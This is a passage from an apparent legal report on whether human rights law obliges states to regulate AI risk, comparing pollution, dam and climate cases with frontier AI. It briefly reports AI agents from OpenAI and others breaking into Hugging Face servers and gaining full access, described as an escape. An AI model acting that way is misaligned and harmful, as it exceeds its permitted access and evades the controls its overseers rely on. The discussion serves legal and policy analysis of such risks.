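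*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) concerned a reservoir above Vladivostok. During exceptional rain in August 2001, the operator released a large amount of water, which flooded the homes below. The European Court of Human Rights allowed three residents to complain under the right to life even though they had escaped without injury. It accepted that the release was unavoidable, since the dam might otherwise have burst, but held Russia responsible because officials had allowed building below the dam, left the river full of debris and never restored the alarm system.

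In September 1999, an emergency commission had called for the river to be cleared and the alarm repaired. The Court held in paragraph 183 that it would not have disproportionately burdened the authorities to have "complied with their own decisions". This helps overseers whose advice a government has accepted and then neglected, because officials cannot easily call a repair unreasonable after agreeing to it. Following the advice might not have been enough, though, because the commission wanted the river to carry at least 30 to 40 cubic metres a second, while the reservoir could release 400.

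A more recent case involved private wrongdoers. For decades people dumped, buried and burned waste on private land in Campania, in southern Italy, and organised criminals were often behind it. About 2.9 million people live in the area, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping put Terra dei Fuochi* (2025). The judges held unanimously that Italy had violated the right to life by not dealing with the problem. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) describes this as the Court's first finding of that kind in a case about environmental pollution. (The *Öneryıldız* case concerned an explosion.)

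The Italian case, *Cannavacciuolo*, may be the best precedent for a claim about AI because the state had not created the danger and the residents did not have to prove that the waste had caused any particular illness. The Court also told Italy to draw up a strategy and set up an independent monitoring mechanism, among other measures (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Italy*, 2025). But there was less scientific doubt about the waste than there is about AI. Nobody seriously disputes that toxic waste can kill, and studies had recorded higher cancer rates in the area.

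In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights also limited who could complain, rejecting claims from associations and from people living outside the municipalities on an official list. No such list exists for the people an AI model might harm.

### What the climate cases did and did not decide

Climate change looks more like the extreme AI scenarios, because the harm lies partly in the future and could reach everyone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a group of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little to cut emissions. The Court found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life under Article 8 of the Convention, but did not decide whether the right to life applied. It accepted only the complaint from the women's association and rejected those of the four women who had applied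 as individuals.

The Swiss case made causation easier to prove, because claimants only have to show that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that they would have been safe if the state had acted. But on the same day the Court rejected a complaint by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries, because those countries' emissions did not bring people living in Portugal within their jurisdiction. If a model developed in Britain killed people in Spain, the victims' families would probably face the same objection if they sued the United Kingdom.

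The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes a wider view. It says in General Comment 36, its guide to the Covenant's right to life, that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. It also expects a state to control companies on its territory whose activities could foreseeably kill people abroad. The Committee also endorses a precautionary approach, but in a passage about the environment.

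The Committee was more cautious when it had to decide a case. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait argued that rising seas threatened their lives. The majority found that Australia had violated their rights to home, private and family life and to their culture. It found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had 10 to 15 years in which to protect them. Druzin and colleagues correctly cite the decision to show that the Committee will consider distant threats, but the distance also helped Australia win on the right to life.

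### The precautionary argument

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The best-known version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment.
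2. Treaties and courts have since applied the principle to public health and hazardous products, so it is now a general principle of international law.
3. It obliges states to act and doesn't merely permit them to. In 2011, for example, a chamber of the international tribunal for the law of the sea treated precaution as part of a state's duty of care wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
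4. Human rights bodies have built precaution into the right to life.
5. Some experts warn that AI could cause irreversible harm on the largest scale. States must therefore assess that risk and regulate the developers.

The second and third steps are open to dispute, as the article acknowledges. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel said in 2006 that the principle's general legal status was still being debated, and one scholar the article cites thinks the principle applies only to the environment. Several of the court decisions in the article also only allow precaution. In a dispute over hormones in beef, the WTO's appeal body said that governments may act on a minority scientific opinion from respected sources. That ruling would help a country defend strict AI rules against a trade complaint, but it doesn't oblige any country to adopt them.

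The fourth step relies partly on *Öneryıldız*, which is weaker support than it looks. Engineers already understood that methane could make the tip explode, and were uncertain only about when. Experts disagree about whether a catastrophe from advanced AI is possible at all. A court could accept everything in *Öneryıldız* and still think a speculative danger needs different treatment.

A more ambitious version of the principle would reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer had to show its model was safe before selling it. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, so it is reasonable to ask them to provide some. Druzin and colleagues favour the reversal but admit that it lacks enough international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read one into a river treaty. It is also unclear what proof would satisfy a regulator, because a test may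 reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings.

### Ümraniye and a frontier developer compared

The analogy is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. The table separates AI agents breaking into other people's computers, a danger that has already appeared, from the possibility of human extinction.

| Element | The Ümraniye tip | AI agents breaking into computers | Human extinction |
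|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rules | National regulations required gas drains | Hacking laws and some AI statutes, with few technical standards for tests | Mostly frameworks that developers write themselves |
| Expert warning | A report on that tip, which later experts confirmed | Incident reports and the developers' own disclosures | General warnings that other experts dispute |
| Identifiable people at risk | Families living fifty metres from the waste | People who depend on connected systems, though nobody can say which | Everyone |
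| Immediacy | The gas was already there | Break-ins have happened; a threat to life is plausible but unproven | Disputed |
| Known, affordable remedy | Gas drains | Isolated tests, restricted networks and working monitors | No agreed technical solution; a worldwide halt would be very costly |
| State authorisation | Public authorities set up and ran the tip | Governments generally allow training without a licence | The same |
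| Causation | Investigators traced the deaths to methane | Records can trace a break-in, but no known death has followed | No event to trace |

Most elements of the state's duty to protect life are present when AI agents break into computer systems. Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* that OpenAI said its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers in July and gained full access to one. Anthropic, Meta and others have reported similar incidents. A government can no longer claim that such an escape is unforeseeable, and any computer security department knows the basic precautions.

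The attack on Hugging Face affected servers and data but did not threaten life, so its victims would have a better claim about privacy or property. If agents broke into the systems that run a hospital or a water plant, the right to life would clearly apply. The *Osman* test might still be hard to meet, because nobody could have identified the patients in advance. But in *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), a case about prisoners who killed a man while they were out of prison, the Court accepted that a state can owe a duty to the public at large, though it found that Italy had not breached that duty.

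The lack of a licence may weaken a claim against the state, but it does not seem to rule one out. The Court said in *Öneryıldız* that Turkey had to act "especially as" the authorities had set up the tip, which suggests that their role strengthened the case but was not essential. Italy never authorised the dumping in Campania and still lost. A government could hardly defend itself by saying that it had never required a licence, because the broader duty obliges it to regulate.

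The *Osman* test fits extinction badly. The people at risk are not identifiable, since they include everyone, and experts disagree partly over how immediate the danger is. There is also no preventive measure equivalent to a gas drain. No court would exist after an extinction to rule on causation, so any claim would have to come beforehand, when the claimant had suffered no harm different from anybody else's. The Swiss women's individual complaints failed for a similar reason, and this difficulty grows with the number of people in danger.

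A claim about extinction would do better under the duty to regulate. In *Kolyadenko* the Court said Russia had to "assess all the potential risks" of running the reservoir (paragraph 166). A claimant could ask for a similar assessment of frontier models, with a legal power to obtain developers' test results and inspect their safeguards. A court could require this without deciding whether AI is likely to kill everyone. The remedy is also affordable, unlike a ban. It would be a modest result for people who expect a catastrophe within a few years, but it is probably the most they could win under current case law.

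### Is precaution too expensive?

The most direct objection to the precautionary argument is that it gives too much weight to imagined harms. Druzin and colleagues quote the law professor John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks. He argues that governments should wait until they know more about the uncertain danger, since the benefits of AI are certain. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, warn that precautionary rules would discourage people from adopting AI and slow economic growth. They would rather governments dealt with actual harms.

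Waiting to regulate makes sense if regulators learn what they need to know before the disaster. Suppose that regulating now would cost $10 billion in lost benefits, and that there is a 1% chance of a disaster that only early regulation would prevent. Waiting is then cheaper only if the disaster would do less than $1 trillion of damage. McGinnis's advice to wait is reasonable for faults that a regulator can correct after the first accident, but much less so for an irreversible loss of control.

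But the same arithmetic can justify almost any precaution. If the loss is human extinction, even a minute probability outweighs a large cost, and people can imagine ways that many technologies might cause extinction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle on similar grounds, because delaying a useful technology can also lead to deaths. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For these, he wants regulators to secure a large margin of safety by the cheapest effective means.

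Under human rights law, the duty to protect life must not impose disproportionate burdens. A court could therefore find a state at fault for not inspecting a developer's test environment, but still refuse to order a halt to AI research, which would cost hundreds of billions. The choice of how to meet the duty is also mainly the state's. A government that preferred audits to licences, or liability to both, would have a good defence if its method worked, and a much stronger one than a government that had adopted no method.

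Official warnings make it harder for governments to claim they did not know about a risk. Katanich reported that in September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the UN Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern about an existential risk. He asked for independent verification and for countries that host AI to agree on "red lines". The speech is not legally binding and contained no new evidence about the size of the risk, but a claimant could cite it to show what governments ought to have known by then.

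### The United States is hard to reach

Most frontier developers are American, and the United States is not a party to the European Convention. But it ratified the International Covenant in 1992, so its critics can build a case on that treaty. A 2023 White House research plan listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks of AI. They can argue that the government therefore foresaw a threat to life from companies on its territory. On this argument, it failed in its duty to protect life because it could have required licences and supervision, as many countries do for other dangerous industries, but did not.

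The sentence in the research plan is useful but limited evidence. It shows that officials took the possibility seriously enough to mention it, which is much less than knowing of a real and immediate risk. The Human Rights Committee's test of a reasonably foreseeable threat is easier to meet. However, the United States has disputed the Committee's view that the Covenant covers people abroad and the conduct of private companies, and this argument depends on both points.

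Even a good argument against the United States would be very unlikely to reach the Committee. The United States has not joined the protocol that lets individuals complain. It does allow complaints from states that accept such complaints themselves, but governments hardly ever use these procedures, and a government that relies on American chips or military protection would have a strong reason not to. If a state did complain and the Committee agreed with it, the Committee, like other overseers in this report, could only advise. It could not fine the United States or order it to pass a law.

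American courts offer little help, because the United States ratified the Covenant on the understanding that people could not enforce it directly there. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepts individual petitions against the United States, but it declined to take up a 2005 petition from Inuit campaigners who wanted the country held responsible for the effects of climate change. The US government also regards the Commission's findings as only recommendations.

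The United Kingdom is a more realistic defendant. It is a party to the European Convention, which British courts can apply themselves, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Ministers may receive specific warnings from the AI Security Institute's tests. If the institute found a lethal danger in a DeepMind model and the government did nothing, a British claimant could argue much as Öneryıldız did.

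European governments may also owe their own residents some protection against American models. The *Osman* test covers only measures within a state's powers, so it doesn't require them to supervise a training run in California. But they can restrict what companies sell in Europe, and the AI Act lets the European Commission do so on a large scale. A government that knew a product was dangerous could not excuse itself merely because the developer was foreign.

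### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, adopted a separate treaty on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is open to countries outside Europe, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day. Signing alone does not commit a country to carry out the treaty. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number by mid-2025.

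Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but note that it doesn't specifically address human extinction. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles general. Article 16, the most relevant provision, requires each country to have measures for identifying and reducing risks to human rights, and to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

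The treaty gives governments a lot of discretion over how they regulate private developers. A country can apply the treaty's main obligations to companies or address their risks through "other appropriate measures". The treaty also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption, like the AI Act's exemption for research, might well have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The treaty does not cover activities that protect national security.

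Countries that join will report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. The treaty has no court of its own and creates no new right for individuals to complain to an international body. Someone injured by a badly regulated model would still have to rely on national law or the older human rights treaties.
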